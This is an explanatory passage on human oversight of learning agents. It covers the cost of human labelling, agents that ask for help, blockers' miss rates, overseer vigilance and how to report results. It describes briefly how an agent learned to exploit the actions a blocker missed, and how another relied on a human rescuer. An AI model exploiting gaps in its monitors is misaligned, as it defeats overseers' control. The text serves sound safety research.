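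These agents learned from far fewer attempts than Frye and Feige's, but they began with a language model's general knowledge. They also had to make a mistake to learn from it, because their warnings came after the dangerous step, whereas a guidance query would have come before it.

Gallego also tested an unreliable source of warnings, which Frye and Feige had left for later work. When half of all safe steps triggered a false warning, the hidden score fell by an average of 15 per cent. The agents limited the damage by looking for warnings that recurred at the same place in several attempts. They were again weakest on the absent-supervisor test, where the score fell by 59 per cent once a fifth of the safe steps triggered false warnings.

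The source's only errors in this experiment were false alarms. A parent who wrongly approves a step into the water makes a more serious mistake, and neither study tested how well an agent would recover from it.

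## How much human time training takes and how to reduce it

Parenting kept an agent almost entirely out of the water with about 50 answers, but the grid was small and a program gave the answers. Overseeing an agent by blocking its actions takes far longer because a person has to judge every action it proposes. Saunders and colleagues calculated how much longer and concluded that their method would not scale to other Atari games.

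### The cost of watching every action

If a person needs t seconds on average to judge one observation, and the blocker needs N observations to learn from, the total time is t × N. Most observations are safe, however, so N depends mainly on how long the person must wait for enough dangerous ones. Saunders and colleagues therefore write the cost as

C = t × ρ × N_cat

where N_cat is the number of catastrophic actions the blocker needs as examples, and ρ is the number of observations the person sees for each of them.

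In Pong, each human judgement took 0.8 seconds, one observation in 166 was catastrophic, and the blocker learned from 120 catastrophes. The human therefore spent 0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours, making judgements.

Both of the last two numbers were unusually low, because the forbidden zone at the bottom of the screen was easy to recognise and a new agent pressing buttons almost at random kept heading into it. After about 200,000 frames the agent had learned to stay away, and it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations. If the researchers had started with an agent like that, perhaps one already trained on a similar game, collecting the same 120 examples to train the blocker would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds. That is about 110 days without a break, or 333 working days of eight hours.

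Saunders and colleagues estimated that a human would need "at least a year" to oversee an agent learning Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player explores many rooms. If walking off a ledge counts as a catastrophe, the human has to keep watching until the agent has reached every room with a ledge. They estimated that this might have taken the algorithms of 2017 about 100 million frames.

Saunders and colleagues assume that a person needs at least 0.1 seconds to judge an observation. At that speed, judging 100 million frames would take 10 million seconds, which is 116 days without a break or 347 eight-hour days. At the Pong overseers' speed, it would take more than seven and a half years of eight-hour days.

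### Why harder tasks and better agents cost more

The three factors multiply, so a task that is ten times worse than Pong on each takes a thousand times as much human time, or about 550 eight-hour days.

Subtle dangers raise t, the time a person takes to judge each observation. In Pong, a glance is enough to see where the paddle is, but someone watching the cup-carrying robot roll along a polished landing has to estimate its speed and braking distance. If each judgement took ten seconds, labelling as many observations as in Pong would take 55 hours.

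N_cat is higher when the dangers are more varied. In Road Runner, the blocker still missed catastrophes in the top right corner of the screen after training on 20,000 labelled frames. Proving that a blocker is reliable can also require more examples than training it. To certify a miss rate of one in a thousand with the conformal method described earlier, designers need roughly 1,000 catastrophes that the blocker was not trained on. In Pong, collecting those would have taken another 37 hours.

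Rare or late dangers raise ρ, and the human must keep watching until there are enough examples of the rarest kind. Suppose the robot heads for the stairs once in 200 steps but meets a child on them only once in a million. The overseer will soon have plenty of examples of the first, but collecting 120 examples of the second would take three years of continuous watching at 0.8 seconds a step. Saunders and colleagues note that in Road Runner, the human labour would have grown by orders of magnitude if the human had needed to watch until the agent reached the second level.

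The formula also implies that the blocker takes more human time to train when the agent behaves better. Each block carries a penalty, so the agent learns to stop trying the blocked actions, and examples become rare while they are still needed to train the blocker. Faster learning can reduce the human time because the agent reaches the distant rooms of Montezuma's Revenge sooner, which shortens the wait for late dangers. It can also increase the human time because the agent learns sooner to avoid the early dangers. Even if the agent seems careful, designers can't drop the blocker, because that caution may not carry over to a new environment.

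### Showing the human more danger

So the person should watch while the agent is still reckless, or designers should keep it reckless for longer. Xu and colleagues did the latter when they collected labels for MBHI, which checks a forecast before the agent acts. They hid the environment's penalty for catastrophes from the agent, so it did not quickly learn to avoid obstacles, and they started some episodes with the agent close to an obstacle.

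Each judgement took about 0.1 seconds, because the human did not have to predict anything. Labelling took about three hours for PuckWorld and the robot arm, and about five hours for the four-legged robot. At that speed, a person could give 108,000 labels in three hours, while the Pong overseers would have needed 24 hours.

These methods do not necessarily expose the agent to more danger in total. The blocker needs the same number of catastrophic attempts whether they happen in an afternoon or over four months, and a person who misses one in a hundred will let through about one of 120 attempts either way. The shorter session may be safer, because the person is less likely to lose concentration. But an agent that starts next to a hazard leaves its overseer less time to react. That did not matter in Xu and colleagues' simulations, where a crash just ended the episode, but it would on a real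 staircase.

Starting the agent near hazards also works only for hazards the designers already know about. To find others, Saunders and colleagues suggest using an agent that explores systematically and aggressively at first, or one that has practised seeking out catastrophes in a simulator. Xu and colleagues suggest using old records that contain accidents, which would require no more human supervision.

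Saunders and colleagues also propose having the human explain what made an action catastrophic. This raises the time per label but may reduce the number of labels needed. If explanations doubled the time per label and cut the number of labels to a third, the total human time would fall by a third.

### Letting the agent ask for help

Taking over less often does not by itself free much of a person's time. The human drivers who trained HACO and PPL steered for less than a third of the steps but had to watch the road throughout. The overseer can do other work only if the program decides when to call them.

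One possible signal is disagreement among several copies of the policy. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, trained a group of networks to imitate an expert and let the learner act only when it seemed trustworthy. According to *CubeDAgger* (2025), this means the networks' average action must be close to the expert's and the standard deviation of their actions must be small.

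Suppose the expert would steer 12 degrees to the right and both limits are 3 degrees. If four networks output 9, 10, 10 and 11 degrees, their average is 10 and their standard deviation is 0.7, so the learner may steer. If they output 2, 4, 16 and 18, the average is still 10, but the standard deviation is 7.1, so the expert keeps control. On a simulated pendulum and a simulated running robot, Menda and colleagues found that this method was safer than other versions of DAgger and that the policy learned better. It doesn't save the expert any work, because the expert must supply an action at every step for comparison with the learner's.

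Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, let the person look away until the robot calls. They also changed the measure of human effort to include the cost of being interrupted:

burden = C × (L + I)

C is the number of times control passes to the human in an episode, L is the time lost in switching to the robot and back, and I is the number of actions the human takes each time. If switching takes as long as 20 actions, ten interventions of five actions each have a burden of 10 × (20 + 5) = 250, while two interventions of 25 actions each have a burden of 2 × (20 + 25) = 90. The intervention rate would be the same, because the human controls the robot for 50 steps in both cases.

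ThriftyDAgger calls the human when a state is novel or risky. It measures novelty by how much the networks disagree, as before. Risk is 1 minus the estimated chance that the robot will reach its goal, with later success counting for less. Hoque and colleagues added the risk measure because some familiar situations leave little room for error, such as moving a fork close to someone's mouth. The human keeps control until the robot's proposed action is close to the human's and the risk has fallen below a second, stricter limit. The stricter limit makes interventions longer but less frequent.

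The supervisor sets the limits on novelty and risk indirectly, by choosing a budget for calls. With a budget of 1 per cent, the robot calls when a state is more novel, or more risky, than 99 per cent of the states it has visited. This is convenient, but the number of calls then depends on the human's availability rather than on the amount of danger. If 5 per cent of the states are dangerous, a robot that asks about 1 per cent must handle most of them without help. Where a single mistake is unacceptable, the designers should set the acceptable risk first and then find enough people to answer the calls.

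Ten people tested the system by supervising three simulated robots while doing a separate task that required concentration. Compared with the next best method, the people did 58 per cent better at their own task and the robots did 80 per cent better at theirs. The test is small, but unlike intervention rates, it measures how much attention the overseer has left for other work.

An agent that asks for help whenever its uncertainty passes a fixed limit can also ask at the wrong times. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) gives two examples from a driving simulator. When a car in front suddenly turned right, the human wanted to intervene, but the networks' disagreement had given no warning. Later in training, the agent could take a certain curve safely, but the networks still disagreed there, so an agent using that measure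 would have kept asking for help.

Their alternative, AIM, learns from the human's interventions when to ask for help. A person first watches the agent for a number of runs and takes over when they see fit. The program then trains a value function with a target of −1 for each action the human took, and +1 for the agent's current action in the same state if it differs from the human's by more than a set amount. The agent asks for help when the value of its proposed action is above a threshold. As its actions come to match the human's, fewer of them receive the +1 target, so it asks less often without anyone setting a schedule. Training also carries high values back to earlier states, so the agent can ask before it reaches the state where it would go wrong.

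Cai and colleagues report that AIM improves on ThriftyDAgger by 40 per cent in both human takeovers and learning speed. But AIM asks for help whenever the robot's action differs enough from the human's, and Hoque and colleagues had criticised such differences as a measure of risk. A robot arm can take many different paths through empty space without harm, while a tiny difference matters when it is gripping something. AIM also learns about danger only from states in which the human has already driven, so it may not ask for help when it meets a hazard unlike any of those.

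Labelling a recording afterwards can save even more time if the only question is when the agent got stuck. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) studied robots that reach states they can't leave by themselves, for instance after knocking an object off the table. Once a robot is stuck, it remains stuck for the rest of the recording, so a person can find the moment it got stuck by repeatedly checking the middle of the remaining stretch. In a recording of 100,000 steps, this takes 17 judgements instead of 100,000. At 0.8 seconds each, that is about 14 seconds instead of 22 hours.

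The program uses the labels to train a classifier that recognises when the robot is stuck and asks a person to reset it. In simulated tasks that involved moving objects, the robot needed only about 100 interventions in 3 million steps, as few as a fifteenth of what earlier methods required. But the method reduces interventions only when failures don't need immediate attention, because the robot requests a reset after it has already knocked the object off the table, and the labels come later still. It also would not work for Pong's forbidden zone, because the paddle can enter and leave the zone many times.

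### Programs that intervene in the human's place

If most interventions are routine, a program can take them over. *UniIntervene*, released in June 2026, does this for robot arms that learn with HIL-SERL. It estimates how far the robot has got with its task as a value V between 0 and 1, and intervenes when progress stalls. Its risk score adds up the shortfall over the last eight steps:

R = (1 − V) × sum of 0.9^i × (0.005 − ΔV_i)

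ΔV_i is the change in value i steps ago, and 0.005 is the progress expected in each step. If the robot has been stuck at V = 0.3 for eight steps, the score is about 0.020. If it is stuck at 0.9, with the task nearly finished, the score is 0.003. The score also stays low after a brief dip in value, which is common when a robot adjusts its grip.

| Task | Human share of steps: HIL-SERL / with UniIntervene | Success: HIL-SERL / with UniIntervene |
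|---|---|---|
| Picking out a toy or real eggplant | 28.7% / 10.0% | 90% / 95% |
| Inserting a tube | 30.2% / 15.8% | 60% / 70% |
| Inserting a memory module | 32.3% / 12.1% | 85% / 95% |
| Wiping a whiteboard | 30.5% / 10.9% | 85% / 90% |
| Folding a towel | 49.8% / 24.1% | 85% / 90% |
| Average | 34.3% / 14.6% | 81% / 88% |

The fall in human control is convincing because it is large on every task. The rise in success is less certain, because chance could easily produce the difference between 81 and 88 successes in 100 trials (20 per task). The human share also leaves out earlier work, since the program draws its recovery goals from a memory of past runs, with 120 to 240 stored goals per task.

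A fixed program has the same weakness as a fixed blocker, because the robot keeps changing while it learns. *UniIntervene++*, from October 2026, therefore learns during the robot's training when to intervene. At each decision point, a scheduler gives control to the robot's policy, to a controller that steers back towards a successful demonstration, or to a program that combines ready-made movements for the task. The scheduler learns from the task reward, minus a penalty for using the controller or the program.

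A scheduler like this could keep relying on the helpers without ever detecting that the robot has improved. UniIntervene++ prevents this by regularly making the robot work alone for a period. The robot passes if it makes enough progress and stays close enough to the demonstrated path. These solo periods get longer after several passes in a row and shorter after a large deviation or a safety failure.

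| Method | Human share of steps | Success |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 54.03% | 83.67% |
| AutoSERL | 14.29% | 73.67% |
| UniIntervene | 18.84% | 83.67% |
| UniIntervene++ | 0.77% | 89.67% |

AutoSERL guides the robot with a single demonstration. These averages also cover five tasks, three of them the same as in the June experiments. The human share for HIL-SERL on the whiteboard task was 63 per cent this time but 30.5 per cent in June, although the same research group ran both experiments. Human shares evidently depend heavily on the operator and the set-up, so comparisons within one experiment are much more reliable than those between experiments.

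UniIntervene++ did not reduce how much help the robots needed during training. Human or automatic helpers controlled them for 56 per cent of the steps, and nearly all of that help was automatic. But on one task, moving a ring, the policy's share of control rose from 36 to 91 per cent as its success rate rose from 0 to 88 per cent.

Part of the saving came from work done before training. The researchers removed the program of ready-made movements on two tasks, and success fell to zero on both. The 0.77 per cent does not include the time somebody has to spend preparing such a program for each task.

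The reported human time also excludes time spent watching. In the longest training run, which took 131 minutes, the human controlled the robot for about 24 seconds. But they still had to step in when the robot entered an unsafe state, mostly early in training, and the scheduler couldn't alert them, so someone had to watch whenever the robot might do something dangerous. These programs have nearly eliminated the work of correcting a stuck robot but have done little to reduce the work of guarding against accidents.

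### When questions can become rare

In theory, an agent can reach a point where it rarely needs to ask for help. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) studies an agent that can either act itself or delegate its next action to an advisor and observe what the advisor does.

The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about how the world works and how the advisor behaves. At regular intervals, it draws one at random, favouring the more probable ones, and follows the best plan under that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list, and if not, it delegates to the advisor.

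Suppose the robot knows that the stairs are either on its left or its right. It can roll forward without asking, because that is safe in both cases, but it has to delegate to the advisor before turning. If the advisor turns right, the robot can rule out stairs on the right, since the advisor would never turn towards them. It will not need to ask about that turn again.

Kosoy's proof assumes that the advisor never does permanent damage and that in every state the advisor has at least some minimum chance of choosing the best action. The advisor may otherwise be mediocre, and the agent can learn to do better. If the agent plans over a horizon of H steps, the number of delegations grows no faster than H^(1/4), so a horizon 10,000 times as long needs at most about ten times as many delegations.

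The result also requires a finite number of states and hypotheses, and the limit on questions grows quickly with the number of hypotheses. Making the list of hypotheses 100 times as long raises the limit more than a thousandfold. A list that covered every house a robot might enter would be enormous, and it would have to include the house the robot is actually in.

In their 2024 paper on avoiding catastrophe, Plaut and colleagues do not use the list. In their worst case, an agent that asks questions ever more rarely is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe because many small risks add up. Suppose a single number describes each situation, and the range of possible numbers is divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other carries a small risk, and asking about one section reveals nothing about the rest. An agent that takes a million steps and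 asks 1,000 questions will leave at least 9,000 sections unexplored. It can only guess in those sections, so it makes about 450,000 mistakes.

If each mistake carries a risk of catastrophe of at most 1 in 20,000, and 1 in 40,000 on average, the mistakes together add up to about 11 expected catastrophes. The agent's chance of surviving every mistake is then roughly 1 in 77,000. A mentor who knew the right action in every section would certainly have survived.

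To rule out such cases, Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of rules that is simple enough to learn from examples. For some of these classes, they must also assume that the situations do not concentrate too heavily on a few difficult cases. They further assume what they call local generalization, which limits the harm from using old advice in a new situation:

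| μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′)) | ≤ L × distance between x and x′

Here μ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, π(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, and L is a constant. Advice from a similar situation x′ can therefore add only a little risk.

Their algorithm keeps track of which rules fit the mentor's answers and acts on one of them. It occasionally asks the mentor a question at random to improve its choice of rule, which keeps mistakes infrequent. It also asks whenever the mentor has never recommended the proposed action in a sufficiently similar situation, which limits the harm from each mistake. As a result, the added risk and the share of steps with a question both shrink towards zero as the number of steps, T, grows.

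How quickly that share falls depends on n, the number of measurements needed to describe a situation. The proven limit on the share is T^(−1/(4n+2)), ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Measurements (n) | Limit on the share of steps with a question | Steps until the limit reaches 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T^(−1/6) | 1 million |
| 2 | T^(−1/10) | 10 billion |
| 10 | T^(−1/42) | 10^42 |

A household robot would need many more than ten measurements. The theorem's limits are for the worst case, and a real agent might need far fewer questions, but the theorem gives no practical assurance of that. Local generalization can also fail if the measurements omit something important. If the robot's sensors do not detect water on the floor, a wet landing looks identical to a dry one, and following advice meant for the dry one may be fatal.

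The guarantee is also only as good as the mentor, because it compares the agent's safety with the mentor's. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to build an application if nobody can act as an almost perfectly safe mentor for it.

The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward, since an agent can avoid catastrophe and still achieve nothing. Under similar assumptions, the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while its questions become rare, even though it can never start again and there are infinitely many possible states. Unlike Kosoy's agent, it is not guaranteed to do better than its mentor.

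Both lines of work count questions and assume that the answer arrives before the agent must act. A robot that asks for help only once a month would do very well by this measure, but if it asks while rolling towards the stairs, someone has to answer within a second or two. The number of questions can therefore fall almost to zero without reducing the hours a person must be available.

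## Testing the overseer, the blocker and the trained agent

When researchers report that human oversight made training safe, they may mean that little harm occurred during training, that the blocker would stop the next dangerous action, or that the trained agent is safe when nothing blocks its actions. Each claim needs its own test, because one can be true while another is false.

In *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, for example, Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025) developed PVP, one of the methods that competed with PPL. They had people use it to train driving agents for 40,000 steps with three different control devices. The agents then drove alone on unfamiliar roads.

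| Device | Crashes in training | Crashes per trip, driving alone | Trips completed alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering wheel | 12 | 1.54 | 81% |
| Gamepad | 21 | 1.31 | 92% |
| Keyboard | 76 | 0.90 | 86% |

Training was safest when people intervened with the steering wheel, but the resulting agent crashed the most when driving alone. Peng and colleagues had too little human time to repeat every experiment, so chance may explain part of this pattern. But an attentive person prevents crashes whether or not the agent is learning. For example, an agent trained by HG-DAgger with the keyboard crashed only 56 times during training, then completed 4.5 per cent of its trips when driving alone.

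Designers can test an agent alone in a simulator by freezing its learning and switching off the guard. On a real machine, they may have to leave the guard on and log every action it stops. This test is more lenient, because each correction returns the agent to familiar states and it never has to deal with the results of its mistakes. The difference matters for agents like the HACO one that steered toward the edge of the road and relied on the human to rescue it.

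### Counting attempts instead of frames

Researchers can measure harm during training per frame, hour or trip. But a blocker's miss rate should be the share of the agent's attempted catastrophic actions that it fails to block, because those attempts are the only actions it can miss.

The Pong agent trained by Saunders and colleagues attempted a catastrophe about once in 100,000 frames after it had mastered the game. At that rate, a million frames without a catastrophe would require the blocker to stop only about ten actions. If the agent never went near the forbidden zone, those frames would not test the blocker at all.

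The catastrophe rate per frame also depends on how often the agent attempts a catastrophe. If a blocker misses one attempt in 20, the experienced Pong agent would cause a catastrophe about every 2 million frames, while a new agent, which makes an attempt every 166 frames, would cause one about every 3,300. Anyone who wants to reuse the blocker with another agent therefore needs its miss rate per attempt and an estimate of how often that agent will make an attempt.

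Designers have to log every blocked action and check a sample of the log, because some of the blocked actions were safe. Counting these false alarms as attempts at unsafe actions makes the blocker look better tested than it is.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a blocker misses each attempt with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it stops all n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent confidence limit is the value of p at which a clean record would occur only 5 per cent of the time:

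(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996.

| Attempts, all stopped | 3/n | Exact limit on the miss rate | Misses in the next 1,000 attempts at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15% | 13.9% | 139 |
| 300 | 1% | 0.99% | 10 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.3 |

The zero counts in Pong and Space Invaders would thus be much stronger evidence for the blocker if they came from 10,000 attempts than if they came from 20. If the blocker misses one attempt, the limit rises to about 4.7/n. Only attempts that are new to the blocker count, which excludes any that designers used to train it or set its threshold.

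A learning agent's attempts break the assumption of independence in two ways, the first of which is repetition. With a fixed blocker, 10,000 attempts at one spot amount to one test repeated 10,000 times. If 10,000 attempts came from only 20 distinct situations, the limit would be closer to 14 per cent than to 0.03 per cent.

The other is that the agent learns from the results. If a catastrophe earns reward, the agent learns to favour the attempts that the blocker misses, as it did in Road Runner, so its next attempt is more likely to get past the blocker than the recorded ones were.

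Designers can estimate the catastrophe rate more defensibly by treating a whole training run as one trial. They start several agents from different random settings and count the runs with at least one catastrophe. Twenty clean runs are still consistent with a catastrophe in up to 14 per cent of future runs. That is a weak guarantee for a lot of work, and it applies only to the same environment and training method. Once an agent has stopped learning, separate trips are closer to independent. Fifty clean trips would be consistent with a crash rate of up to about 6 per cent per trip.

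### How reliable is the human?

The overseer has a miss rate too. Peng and colleagues prove a limit on harm in training much like the one for HACO. The expected number of unacceptable actions, with later ones counting for less, is at most

(κ + εψ) / (1 − γ)

Here κ is the share of steps on which the agent does something unacceptable and the human fails to intervene, ε is the error rate of the human's own actions, ψ is the share of steps the human controls, and γ is the discount factor. With κ = 0.001, ε = 0.01, ψ = 0.3 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 0.4. If the agent makes the same errors but the human misses four times as many of them, κ rises to 0.004 and the limit to 0.7.

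People can easily become that much worse when dangers are rare. In an artificial baggage-screening task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the share of targets that people missed rose fourfold when researchers cut the share of trials containing a target from 50 to 1 per cent. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained observers can miss 40 per cent or more of targets when at most one case in ten contains one. Training does not remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of it in radiologists, airport security officers and drivers watching for road hazards.

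In cancer screening and baggage checks, well below 1 per cent of real cases contain a target, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026). Pong was in this range from the start, with one catastrophic action in 166. A paddle near the bottom of a screen is much easier to spot than a tumour, so the miss rates from those tasks do not apply to Pong. But an overseer is probably still more likely to miss a given mistake when the agent seldom makes one. Total harm can fall even so. For example, if attempts at catastrophic actions become 1,000 times rarer and the overseer misses four times as large a share of them, 250 times fewer get through.

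Attention also declines with time. In the research that *Underload on the Road* reviews, most of the decline comes in the first 15 minutes of a watch, and performance then levels off over the next 30 to 90 minutes. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* cites a study in which detection fell by 15 per cent during 30 minutes of a monotonous task.

The evidence from driving is more mixed. In *Mind the road*, people in a simulator watched for hazards while driving either manually or with partial automation. Time had no significant overall effect on how fast they responded. But their responses slowed slightly under partial automation, which is closer to an overseer's job, and stayed fairly stable in manual driving.

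Even an alert person needs time to react. The Pong overseers took 0.8 seconds per judgement, with the game slowed down. The car in Peng and colleagues' main driving simulator took ten actions a second, so the same delay would let eight actions through, and at 20 metres per second the car would travel 16 metres. Their participants did not see the agent's proposed actions while driving, because there was no time to read them, and could respond only to what the car was already doing. *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur* gives the Paddington rail disaster of 1999 as an example of the harm delay can cause. After a slow response to a stop signal, a train travelled another 600 metres into the path of an oncoming one.

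These findings make it risky to extrapolate from short experiments to shifts of several hours. Li and colleagues, who developed HACO, limited sessions to about an hour and gave participants at least three hours' rest afterwards, as did Peng and colleagues. On that schedule, an eight-hour shift would need four people, each watching for two separate hours. If one person watches throughout, designers should measure that person's performance well after the first 15 minutes and again near the end of the shift. The vigilance research observed the levelling-off over less than two hours, so it provides little evidence about the fourth or fifth hour.

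The agent can also make the overseer's work harder. When Peng and colleagues let their agent choose its actions partly at random, it swerved often, and participants found it hard to respond when it suddenly headed for the side of the road. They had to drive for 12,300 steps instead of 6,600, and the agent's success rate fell from 73 to 20 per cent. Five participants also rated how relaxed they felt while training different agents, where 5 meant most relaxed. HACO's jerky agent scored 2.3 and PVP's smoother one scored 4.7.

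Designers can measure an overseer's miss rate by planting dangerous actions and using a backup to stop any that the overseer misses. Anthropic's test with planted commands worked this way. But planted dangers have to be more common than real ones. If a danger appeared once per 100,000 frames, at 0.8 seconds a frame, an overseer would have to watch continuously for more than 18 days to see 20 of them. A practical test will therefore make the overseer look better at catching real dangers than they are.

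Planting is also less useful for reducing misses. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to help people find rare targets, including slowing their responses and having them work in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also caused more false alarms.

### What each kind of overseer can show

The main experiments used very different overseers.

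| Experiment | Overseer | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|
| HIRL on Atari games | Two of the researchers | What people can do when they know exactly what to look for |
| HACO in a driving simulator | One paid person per experiment | What a rested driver can achieve, but little about differences between people |
| PVP and PPL in a driving simulator | Five students with driving licences in each study | Some of the variation between people |
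| Further PPL experiments | A trained network | How methods compare under the same oversight |
| Parenting | A program with perfect judgement | Whether the method works when every answer is right |

A program costs less than a human overseer and is consistent, but testing with one can hide problems that arise with people. Li and colleagues used a trained network as the guardian in an earlier method. When they replaced it with a person for HACO, they had to design a way to handle late interventions.

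Cai and colleagues, who developed PPL, ran the same driving comparison with people and with a network. The network took over whenever a forecast showed the car crashing, leaving the road or driving very slowly. All the agents in this table trained for 10,000 steps.

| Method | Success alone: trained by people / network | Steps driven by overseer: people / network |
|---|---|---|
| PPL | 76% / 81% | 29% / 18% |
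| PVP | 46% / 56% | 49% / 25% |
| Imitation with extra weight on takeovers | 23% / 33% | 52% / 27% |
| HACO | 11% / 36% | 63% / 26% |

Cai and colleagues tested seven interactive methods, and every one did better with the network than with people, even though the network completed only 83 per cent of its own trips and the people completed 95 per cent. The network also had to drive less than the people did. The ranking of the methods hardly changed, with only the last two swapping places. In this study, testing with a program was therefore a good way to find out which methods were better, but not how much human effort each would take.

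The ranking of methods is not always so stable. Teegavarapu and colleagues had four people supervise six methods on two simulated tasks, then repeated the comparison with the people replaced by three programs that differed in when they intervened. The program that intervened when progress stalled ranked the methods exactly as the people had. The one that intervened at random improved HIL-SERL's results, and the one that reacted to bad individual actions favoured HG-DAgger.

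When the corrections came from a policy that always succeeded, most methods soon did well, including those that simply imitate the overseer, but the differences between methods grew as the corrections got worse. Researchers who test only with a perfect overseer may therefore pick a method that works poorly with real people. Teegavarapu and colleagues ranked methods by task success, however, so even their best program may be a poor stand-in for a person guarding against accidents.

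Accuracy is as misleading for a simulated overseer as for a blocker. A program that never intervened would be right about 92 per cent of the time on Teegavarapu and colleagues' held-out test data. For *MILE* (2025), ten people supervised a real robot and intervened 30 to 40 per cent of the time. The researchers' model of human intervention did better than a sensible baseline, a rule that always predicted no intervention.

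### Why HACO scored 83 per cent and then 11

HACO completed 83 per cent of its trips on unfamiliar roads after 30,000 training steps in Li and colleagues' experiments, but 11 per cent after 10,000 steps in Cai and colleagues' comparison. Inexperience with HACO is unlikely to explain the gap, because the two teams share some members. A much harder test is also an unlikely explanation, because both teams used the same simulator, and human drivers completed 98 per cent of their trips in the first study and 95 per cent in the second.

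The shorter training must explain some of the difference, but it cannot explain all of it. When Peng and colleagues trained HACO for 40,000 steps, longer than in the original study, it completed 35.5 per cent of its trips after training with a steering wheel, 13.9 per cent with a keyboard and none with a gamepad.

They blame extreme control signals. People tend to push a gamepad's stick as far as it will go, while a keyboard changes the steering in small increments and a wheel produces the fewest extremes. HACO's training widens the gap between the value of the human's action and the value of the agent's, and that part of the formula sets no limit on the gap. The agent can therefore learn to copy the most extreme movements. PVP instead minimises

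(Q(s, a_h) − 1)² + (Q(s, a_n) + 1)²

which pulls the human's action towards a value of 1 and the agent's towards −1, and penalises values beyond those targets. PVP completed at least 81 per cent of its trips with every device. Li and colleagues' driver had used a wheel, but Cai and colleagues' participants used a gamepad or keyboard, so the device probably lowered HACO's score in the later study.

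The two wheel results still differ by 48 points. The driver may be one reason, since the human drove for 28 per cent of the steps in the original study and 53 per cent in the later one. The software settings also differed. For example, the original program learned from 1,024 recorded steps at a time and the later one from 128. Timing also differed in Cai and colleagues' comparison, which used ten-step intervals for every method. HACO's original driver could take over at any moment, and the method does worse with fewer, longer takeovers.

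These experiments changed several things at once, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. A fairly small study could separate some of them. Five people could each train HACO once with a wheel and once with a gamepad, using the same settings, and the researchers could test every agent after 10,000 and 30,000 steps. The ten runs would take a little over eight hours of driving.

Until then, 83 per cent is best read as what HACO can achieve in favourable conditions, and 11 per cent as the result of a short trial with new people and different controls. Li and colleagues reported a standard deviation of only 4 points over three repeats, but that measures variation within one set-up, not how far the score could fall in another.

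### What researchers should state

- **Harm in training:** how many catastrophes occurred, in how many runs, and what counted as one. Peng and colleagues' simulator, for instance, adds to the crash count at every step of contact, so one long scrape can count several times.
- **The blocker:** how many catastrophic actions the agent attempted, how many got through, how varied they were, and the 95 per cent limit on the miss rate. Researchers should also give the number of false alarms.
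- **The agent alone:** how it performed with the guard off and learning frozen, over how many trips, and how a person did on the same test. They should say whether they chose the best saved version of the agent after seeing its test results, as Peng and colleagues did, because this favours lucky ones.
- **The overseer:** how many people took part, their experience, the device, the length of each watch and the rest between watches, with reaction times and miss rates from late in a session.
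- **Any simulated overseer:** what it could see, when it intervened, how good its corrections were, and whether the main results held with people.
- **The budget:** total training steps, steps under human control, and hours of watching, including those in which the human did nothing.
- **Variation:** the software settings, and the spread of results between people as well as between repeated runs.
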